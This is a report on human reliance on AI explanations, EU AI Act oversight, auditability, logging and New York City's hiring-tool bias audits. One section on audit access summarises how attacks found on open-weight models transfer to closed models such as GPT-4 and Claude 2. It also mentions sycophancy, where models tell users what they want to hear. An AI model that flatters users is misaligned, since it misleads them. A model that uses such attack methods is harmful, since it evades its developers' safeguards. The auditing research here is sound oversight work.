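Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, their accuracy was 89%. When they also saw an explanation, it was 88%. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether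 it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The exception was book reviews, where one type of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task unaided.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that such results arise because people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's route on the maze, and the route went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

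The highlighted route reduced how often people accepted wrong advice in the largest mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve unaided, but not in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, because following them also took effort. When the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted the wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. A larger bonus for correct answers also made people more careful.

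A loan officer can rarely verify an AI system's recommendation with one simple check. If the explanation mentions a missed phone bill in March, she can quickly confirm it in the customer's file, but the file doesn't show whether card debt deserved more weight than the missed bill.

### Experiments with language models

More recent experiments use language models, whose explanations are fluent and often hard to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave science and mathematics problems to groups of 25 people who could not solve them unaided, and half the answers were again wrong. The figures below for the second study are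 derived from its reported accuracy rates.

| Study | What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| | Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| | Explanation in favour | 75% | 58% |
| | The model's reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
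| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In both studies, an ordinary explanation made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations are "persuasive but not informative", which is a stronger claim than their figures support. With an explanation supporting the answer, people judged 58% of the answers correctly, compared with 54% without one, because they accepted more of the right answers. That may suit an employer who cares about average accuracy, but it also makes staff more likely to accept the system's error when it wrongly rejects an applicant.

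Sources, and arguments on both sides, made people better at rejecting wrong answers. But 189 of the 308 people in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a source. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) found that people checking factual claims used the underlying evidence less often when they also had a written explanation. Mistakes in an explanation help only readers who notice them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who missed an error in a model's reasoning trusted it about as much as people who read reasoning without errors.

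Experts may benefit more from explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw a model's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone. Part of this advantage came from the diagnoses themselves, which were right in 80% of cases when the model wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. When the researchers kept only the cases where the advice was equally good in every group, the reasoning had no significant effect. The reasoning didn't make the radiologists noticeably more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, but a list of five possible diagnoses did, even though it was meant to make them consider alternatives.

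### What human review has to involve

Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people demand human intervention in some automated decisions but does not define "human intervention". In joint guidance from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies. Rerunning the program and reporting the same score does not meet this standard.

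Article 14 of the AI Act, which takes effect with the other high-risk duties, governs supervision of the system while it is in use. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not give the affected person a right to have her case reviewed, so Ms Moreau would still need the GDPR for that.

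A reviewer can have all the formal powers and still do little more than approve what the system suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people given recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they had chosen equally across groups.

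Forming their own view first may help reviewers. In another of the experiments on flat prices, participants made an estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares separate experiments. At a bank, this approach would take some extra staff time, since the reviewer would have to read the whole file before seeing the score.

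A bank can't tell whether its reviews are nominal by counting how often they change the result. Suppose a reviewer overturns 20 of 1,000 refusals. If only those 20 were wrong, she caught them all, but if 100 were wrong, she missed 80. The bank could find out by mixing into her caseload 50 test files that it knows the system wrongly refused. If she overturns only 15 of them, she is missing 70% of such errors, and the bank should look at her workload and at what she sees on her screen.

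Job applicants seem to value human involvement more than a right to appeal. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an experiment on which hiring processes people prefer, human involvement had an effect of 0.286 when the system's error rate was 10%, compared with 0.150 for a right to appeal and 0.066 for a bias audit. Given how often people follow wrong suggestions, applicants may be overestimating how much human involvement protects them. An appeal to someone who has not seen the system's result might protect them better, if they file one. When reviewers keep overturning the same kind of refusal, someone needs the authority to change the system, or it will keep refusing people who don't appeal.

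## What makes a system auditable: records, documents and access

To find out whether a system keeps making the same mistake, someone has to examine hundreds of decisions, including those that nobody appealed, because a reviewer who overturns one refusal has seen only that case. Examining so many decisions is possible only if the people who built and ran the system kept the right records and let someone else see them.

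### Four conditions

An outsider can check a claim about a system only if four things are in place:

1. a criterion to check the system against
2. evidence that survives until the check
3. access to that evidence for the checker
4. a checker who is free to report the findings

A system can fail on any one of these. Suppose a software company advertises its hiring tool as "fair" but never defines the word. An examiner with every record can report that the tool invites 40% of the men and 34% of the women to interview, but not whether the company kept its promise.

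If a welfare office recalculates everyone's fraud score each month and overwrites the old one, past scores are lost. When a claimant who lost her benefit in March finds a lawyer in June, nobody can establish what her score was in March.

A university ranks applicants with rented software. The vendor stores every ranking but does not answer questions from outsiders, and its contract forbids the university from showing them anything. An auditor therefore has no access to the evidence.

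Suppose a bank gives an audit firm all its records but reserves the right to approve the report. The firm finds a serious fault and the bank never releases the report, so its customers and regulator don't learn about the fault. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes a similar weakness in companies' internal audits, whose results rarely reach outsiders.

Whether a system is auditable also depends on the claim an examiner wants to check. If a bank stores applicants' scores but not their sex, the examiner can confirm that identical applications get identical scores, but can't compare men's scores with women's.

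### Auditing a system that nobody can explain

An auditor can check many claims about a system's behaviour from its inputs and outputs alone, without knowing how the model arrives at a score. If a vendor claims that the name on an application makes no difference, the auditor can change the names on 1,000 stored applications and run them again. Conversely, a bank can use a points card to explain each refusal, but if it keeps no records, nobody can check how the staff applied the card.

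Explainability and auditability help each other. According to Ms Moreau's letter, her estimate would have been 5.8% with €2,500 of card debt. An examiner can confirm this figure in minutes if the bank kept her data and the model version, but probably can't if it didn't. An examiner who can read a model's rules also knows what to test, whereas with an opaque model she has to guess. For example, if the rules deduct points for gaps in employment, she can check whether this affects mothers more than other applicants.

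### The technical file

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep it up to date. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents under nine headings. An auditor would probably find these items most useful:

- the system's version, how it relates to earlier versions, and the relevant changes the provider has made over its life
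- what the system optimises for, and the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- any ready-made models or tools from other companies, and how the provider used or modified them
- the test methods, the measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory impacts, and test reports with dates and the signatures of those responsible
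- the expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups

The dates and signatures make it harder for a provider to run a test after a scandal and present it as older, and they show an investigator whom to question. Nobody could recover the design reasons by testing the finished product. If a hiring tool marks people down for employment gaps, the file should help show whether the developers intended this or overlooked it.

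The Act also supplies part of the criterion. Under Article 9(8), in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must test against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand. The provider chooses the threshold, within the Act's general requirement of an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Suppose a provider decides that its tool must agree with experienced recruiters on at least 85% of applications, and the tool reaches 81%. The provider can lower the threshold to 80%, but the file should then record the change.

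Small and medium-sized companies may present the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. The 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps. How much an auditor can learn about a small company's hiring tool will depend partly on how much detail the form requires. Verma and colleagues report that developers often see documentation as time-consuming and unnecessary, partly because they work on several projects at once. That attitude would leave many older systems without the material for an Annex IV file, and design reasons are hard to reconstruct years later.

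For 10 years after placing the system on the market, the provider must keep the file, the quality management documents and the declaration that the system conforms with the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*). This duty, like the duty to write the file, starts in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

### Information from suppliers

A provider often can't write the whole file alone. If a recruitment software company builds its tool on a language model rented from a large developer, it may know little about the model's training data. Article 25(4) therefore requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. People who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. In its July 2026 amendments, the European Union made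 breaches of this duty subject to fines.

The warehouse company that rejected Mr Haddad might itself be a provider. Under Article 25(1), a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. Instructing a general chatbot to screen job applicants probably counts as such a change. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate with the company. Under the amended article, this includes providing enough documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing.

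However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot developer can do this by adding a sentence to its terms of use. The warehouse company would then have to write a technical file without this right to the information the file must contain. It could still ask for a written agreement under Article 25(4), but a developer that forbids the use is unlikely to sign one. This gives employers a strong reason to buy a tool whose provider accepts the duties that apply to hiring systems.

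### Logs and how long they last

The technical file describes the system in general, but to find out what happened to one applicant, an auditor needs the logs, which the system records automatically as it runs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record logs throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The listed purposes do not include helping an applicant contest a decision, although the same records would often be useful for that.

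Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for hiring tools, and the German appliedAI Institute concludes that the provider must work out what to record from its risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. The institute also suggests giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier, so that an investigator can trace a model back to the data used to build it.

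Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The provider's duty is in Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, and the deployer's is in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep their logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. (Data protection law can limit how long anyone keeps such records.)

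The six months are short compared with the 10 years for the technical file. Suppose a hiring tool goes on the market in January 2028 and rejects an applicant on 3 March. If six months counts as appropriate, the employer may delete the log entry in early September, while the test reports remain until January 2038. If the applicant learns in October that the tool may discriminate, an expert could examine its test results but not what it did with his application. An employer would find it hard to defend six months as "appropriate" if applicants can still sue after that, but the Act does not settle the point.

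The company that supplies the underlying language model may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring system. Neither retention duty then covers the records on its servers, so the system's provider has to secure them by contract.

### A log entry for one rejection

Suppose the warehouse company screens Mr Haddad's application in March 2028. The model gives each applicant a score out of 100, the company rejects anyone below 60, and a recruiter confirms each result. With invented details, a useful log entry might look like this:

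| Field | Entry | What nobody can find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2028, 09:14:07 | Which rules applied that day, and in what order things happened |
| Model version and settings | The vendor's exact version identifier, and the setting for randomness | Whether the same model would reject him again |
| Prompt version | Screening instructions, version 12 | Whether the company told the model to prefer uninterrupted employment |
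| Input | The exact text sent to the model, including a recruiter's note, and its hash | Whether the model read his real application, and what else it read |
| Output | Score of 52, with the full text of the answer | Whether the reason in his letter came from the model or from someone else |
| Threshold | 60, raised from 50 on 1 March | Whether he would have passed a week earlier |
| Human action | Recruiter 17 opened the result at 09:20:10 and confirmed it at 09:20:19, without opening the application | Whether anyone reviewed the decision |

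The threshold is easy to forget because it is usually set in the software around the model. It decided this case, since a score of 52 was enough to pass in February. An auditor with only the model and the application could reproduce the 52 and still not know why the applicant failed.

An outsider can use the times in the last row to check a claim about human oversight. Nine seconds on one file proves little, because the recruiter might have read the application the day before. But if the median over 2,000 rejections is nine seconds, and the recruiters rarely open an application, the company will struggle to argue that people make the decisions.

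A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly produces a different string, and nobody can rebuild a long document from its hash. Storing only the hash keeps less personal data, but it also preserves less evidence. If the company deletes the application and Mr Haddad still has his copy, an examiner can check that his copy matches the one the company received, provided the hash covers exactly the same file. Often the hash instead covers text that software extracted from a PDF, which may be missing a column or a date. The company should hash the text that the model received, and keep that text for as long as it keeps the entry. If it stores only the hash of the extracted text and Mr Haddad has only the PDF, the examiner can't tell from a mismatch whether his PDF differs from the one he submitted.

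Hashes can also reveal later editing. Each entry can include the hash of the one before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\Vert\, h_{i-1})$$

Here *H* is the hash function, *e*ᵢ is the new entry, and the bars mean that the two texts are joined before hashing. If someone changes the threshold in an old entry from 60 to 50, that entry's hash and every later one no longer match. The company could hide such a change by recalculating the whole chain, so it should send the latest hash to an outsider every day. Article 12 does not require any of this, but without some such protection an auditor has to trust that the company has not altered its own records.

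The log still leaves out anyone who never reached the model. If the application form rejects people without a forklift licence before screening starts, they will go unrecorded unless the form keeps its own record.

### Updates, varying outputs and agents

Companies that rent a language model often call it by a general name, and the vendor decides which version runs. An entry with only the general name doesn't show which version scored Mr Haddad. The company should request a fixed version where the vendor offers one and record the identifier returned with each answer. Vendors also retire old versions, after which nobody can rerun the decision, so the contract should state how long each version will remain available to examiners.

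The company can test whether an update changes its decisions. Suppose it keeps 200 past applications for this purpose and runs the old version on them twice. The two runs give different decisions on 9 applications because the outputs vary by chance. The new version disagrees with the old one on 31. Chance would account for about 9 of these, so the update probably caused the other 22 or so. Without the second run of the old version, the company would have attributed all 31 to the update.

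An update to a high-risk system can also have legal consequences, because the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment for any substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. It is less clear when a vendor's routine update to an underlying model counts as substantial. The provider can consider the question only if the vendor tells it about the update, so their agreement should require notice.

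When a model's output varies between runs, a single rerun that contradicts the log does not prove the log false. The company ran Mr Haddad's unchanged application 100 times, and the model rejected it 88 times. An examiner who runs it once therefore has about a 12% chance of getting an invitation, even if the log correctly records a rejection. If all 100 runs had produced invitations, the log would almost certainly be wrong or incomplete. The log has to include the original output because a rerun may not reproduce it.

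The log should also contain every run, including those the recruiter discarded. If a recruiter runs a friend's equally weak application up to five times and keeps the best result, the friend's chance of an interview rises from 12% to 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. If the log kept only final results, this would look like an ordinary invitation.

Agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as web search and email, need a longer record. Suppose the company gives an agent 300 applications and it makes 40 tool calls for each. One call might return a news story about another Mr Haddad, and the agent might lower the applicant's score because of it. An entry with only the application and the score would not show the mistake, so the company needs a record of each of the 12,000 calls, with the request, the material that came back and the step that prompted it. The record should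 keep a copy of the news story rather than just a link, since the page may change or disappear. Separate software should write these records, and the agent should have no permission to alter them.

The European Union's 2026 amendments list "Agentic AI" among the codes for the types of system an outside assessor is competent to examine. They don't specify which fields an agent's logs must contain, so providers have to derive these from the general purposes in Article 12, as they do for other hiring tools.

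### Who checks a system before it goes on sale

For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own system, and no outsider has to read its documentation. Article 43(2) requires this procedure, called internal control, for seven of the eight areas, including employment, education, essential services such as credit, and law enforcement. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the system complies, and checks its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale.

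Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an organisation a member state has designated to assess conformity, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority does this instead.

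Article 43(2) contradicts the account by Verma and colleagues, in which notified bodies also evaluate systems for hiring, education and welfare before deployment. A buyer who relied on that account might wrongly assume that an independent body had examined a hiring tool. Internal control is not an audit, because the people responsible for the system judge it themselves.

Internal control is practical because providers know their systems best and member states have been slow to set up the bodies that would do outside assessments. But it lets a provider with a commercial interest in the result interpret requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy for its own system. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Evidence of how well internal control works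 will be scarce until some time after the duties begin in December 2027.

### Who may look afterwards

Once a system is in use, outside checks depend mainly on market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. For a bank's credit scoring, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. For systems in policing, migration and justice, it is the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions.

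The European Commission's *Article 74* entitles these authorities to full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where relevant to their work. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. This restriction probably hinders investigators little in most cases, because they can learn much more about whom a machine-learning system rejects by running it than by reading its code. The list does not include the deployer's logs, so to get them an authority relies on its general powers under EU product law and on the deployer's duty to cooperate.

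If an investigation stalls because the developer of a general-purpose model withholds information, the investigating authority can ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to enforce access. The Office must then pass on, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant, according to the provision quoted in the commentary *Article 75*.

Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents under Article 77. Under the 2026 amendment, they send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must get the material from the provider or deployer if necessary and hand it over "without undue delay". This may help an equality body with few investigators, because a stronger authority asks on its behalf. But the equality body now depends on how quickly that authority works, and the article sets no deadline in days. Bodies that can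 demand documents directly under other laws keep that power.

The AI Office itself supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions to the first category include critical infrastructure, financial institutions' own systems and the administration of justice. If a chatbot developer sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the Office would supervise the developer, while a national authority would supervise the warehouse company that used the tool. If an unrelated software company built the tool on the same model, the national authority would normally supervise both the software company and the warehouse company.

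Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and to keep any data it considers necessary. It can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. To enforce its decisions, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

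Mr Haddad, journalists and academic researchers cannot use any of these powers. He can complain to the authority, but the log entry may be deleted before it investigates. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act on a case referred by a national authority, which could take up most of the six months that companies must keep their logs. The Office can prevent the logs from being deleted by issuing an early retention order. The amended Act lists this power as additional to those of an ordinary market surveillance authority, so a national authority investigating the warehouse company may need a basis in national law to issue such an order.

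## What audits can establish and what compulsory audits have found

An auditor can draw conclusions only about what she could examine. She can test whether names affect the results of the warehouse company's screening tool by rerunning applications with the names changed, but this won't show whether recruiters ever read the applications, or whether the developers knew about a problem and did not fix it.

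Much of the evidence on compulsory audits comes from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Researchers and state auditors have since examined how the law works in practice.

### What different kinds of access allow an auditor to conclude

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and observes the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor examine everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers other information about the model, such as its training data, documentation,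 internal test results and details of how an organisation uses the system.

For the warehouse company's screening tool, the main kinds compare roughly like this:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she can conclude | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Run 1,000 applications again with only the name changed | How often the name changes the result for applications like these | Whether it matters more for other applications, and why |
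| White-box | Find where the model represents an applicant's sex, remove it and see whether the result changes | Whether the model relies on sex in these cases, even if it inferred it from something other than the name | Whether recruiters follow the score |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, test reports and logs, and interview staff | Where a bias probably came from, who knew about it and who really decides | How the model treats applications that nobody has tried |

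A black-box test that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. Suppose the tool always gives the same answer to the same application, and the auditor changes the name on 1,000 randomly chosen applications and no decision changes. If the name mattered in 0.3% of cases, she would still have about a 5% chance of finding none, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. She can therefore be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 0.3%. At a company with 100,000 applications a year, 0.3% is 300 applications. And if the tool makes this mistake only for people with foreign diplomas, a sample from a branch that gets no such applicants won't reveal it.

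### Whether querying a system is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the system. A modern AI system accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones to try, so their results depend on those choices, and they tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. Auditors who can only send queries also can't examine the parts of the system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the model's answer. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

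White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient because the auditor can calculate how each small change in the input would change the output, and follow those calculations towards a failure. This works so much better than guessing that people without such access to a model sometimes develop an attack on a model with public weights, then try the same text on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. An auditor who can train the model further can also check whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed return after training on a few new examples.

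Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might want to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. She can find examples by querying it, but finding none proves little. She would have stronger evidence that politics did not affect the answers if no classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether the user was conservative or liberal. This would still depend on how good the classifiers were, and the researchers acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

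Outside-the-box information helps auditors decide what to test. For example, if they know that a hiring tool was trained on the ratings of recruiters from one country, they know to test it on applicants from other countries. They can also check whether the company responded reasonably to its own test results, which they cannot establish from the model alone.

Companies have argued the opposite. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google may well be right about source code, but its argument doesn't apply to weights or training data.

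*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits more carefully, treating query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries work on any kind of model, and the results are certain to reflect what the system does in practice, whereas a developer's documentation may not. Query access also avoids some of the risks of stronger access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, so it doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues, who think they often do.

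The main objection to deeper access is that a company's models or secrets might leak. Whether a company can legally refuse access on grounds of confidentiality is a separate question. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. Auditors can run their programs on the company's own servers, so the model's weights never leave the company. They can work on site in secure rooms, much as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They can also sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. A company's own employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, since rivals regularly try to recruit them. Nobody has yet worked out how to give remote auditors full flexibility without letting them reconstruct the model.

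How much access an auditor needs depends mostly on the claim being checked. A claim about a hiring tool usually concerns how often it rejects people in each group, which an auditor can check with queries and good records. A developer's claim that its model will never help anyone build a biological weapon is harder to check with queries, because a single exception would make it false and random queries are a poor way to find rare exceptions. In both cases, the audit report should state what access the auditor had and which methods she used, as Casper and colleagues recommend. Without those details, readers can't tell whether an audit that found no problems could have found them.

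### When a gap is more than chance

The usual measure in US audits of hiring tools is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool invites 30% of men and 20% of women to interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look, though a ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that the tool is fair.

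Whether a gap of this size could be due to chance depends on how many people the auditor examined. The standard test divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would typically produce:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes, and *p* is the overall selection rate, which is 25% if the groups are the same size. Statisticians conventionally treat a gap as more than chance if *z* is above 1.96, because equal treatment would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

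| People in each group | Invited | *z* | Chance of a gap this large under equal treatment | 95% range for the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 men, 20 women | 1.6 | About 10% | 0.41 to 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 300 men, 200 women | 5.2 | Less than one in a million | 0.57 to 0.78 |

With 100 people in each group, the auditor can't rule out chance. She also can't report that the tool is fair, because the data are compatible with an impact ratio of 0.41, which would be a severe disparity. At the same rates, about 145 people in each group would have been enough for statistical significance at the 5% level.

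Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If a tool invites 30% of 10,000 men and 28.5% of 10,000 women, *z* is 2.3, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, yet the impact ratio is 0.95. An audit report should therefore give the number of people in each group as well as the ratio. Whether the difference is unlawful also depends on whether the tool measures something the job requires. Other measures of fairness may give different results.

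### New York City's bias audits

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool for hiring or promotion in the city. They must have an independent bias audit no more than a year old and publish a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates that they use such a tool and which characteristics it assesses. Candidates can ask for a different procedure, but they aren't entitled to one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

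The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The audit doesn't cover age, so it would have missed the iTutorGroup software's rejection of older applicants. This law also sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3 as long as the employer publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

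If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no results, the city's rules require the auditor to count how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide a gap at the employer's real cut-off. Suppose that 510 of 1,000 men and 490 of 1,000 women score above the median, a women-to-men ratio of 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 200 candidates, 130 men and 70 women, the ratio falls to 0.54.

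The most consequential part of the law is the definition of a covered tool. A tool counts only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision

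Two employers can therefore rent the same tool and have different duties. A company that gives the tool's score 50% of the weight, the interview 30% and experience 20% needs an audit. A company that gives the score 40% and the interview 45% needs one only if it uses the score to overrule people. Applicants can't see these weights, and in practice each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

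### What 391 employers had published

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first large attempt to find out how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers then checked the students' findings and gave employers a chance to correct them.

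| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because an employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it hasn't published. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and one had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York.

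The sample was also limited mainly to employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the law had been in force for only about four months. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants. The study is better evidence about job seekers' experience. Even trained students found the documents hard to locate, and none of the audit reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

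The published reports do not establish that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair, even though only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

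Selective publication could strongly distort the picture. Suppose auditors test 100 tools and half of them fall below 0.8. If every employer with a good result publishes it and only one with a bad result does, the public sees 51 reports, 98% of them good. The real reports contain about the same proportion of good ratios, though this doesn't prove that employers published selectively.

Employers have a clear reason to keep a bad result private, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine only if the city finds out that it uses a covered tool. The fine could in theory reach $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but for many employers it probably looks like the smaller risk. A minimum ratio in the law would not remove this incentive, since employers with bad results would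 have even more to hide. The researchers instead propose that the law cover any system that outputs a simplified score or ranking of job seekers, however the employer uses it, which would remove much of the employer's discretion. They also propose that employers submit their reports to a common repository, where a missing report would be easier to notice.

The reports left out about 20% of impact ratios because the group made up less than 2% of the data, as the city's rules allow. This mostly affected Indigenous people. The rule is meant to avoid misleading figures from small samples, but a minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage. Employers that use the same vendor's tool can pool their data, so an audit might cover 500,000 applicants. The auditor could then leave out a group with 1.5% of them, even though it would have 7,500 members, far more than the 145 needed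 in the earlier example. In an audit of 2,000 applicants, the auditor would have to report the ratio for a group with 3% of them, which would be only 60 people.

### The state's review of the city's enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to fill this gap. She said the department had not received many complaints and promised to continue an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

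A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants seldom know whether a covered tool has scored them. Some complaints may also never have reached the department. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. State auditors had posed as complainants and called the city's information line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

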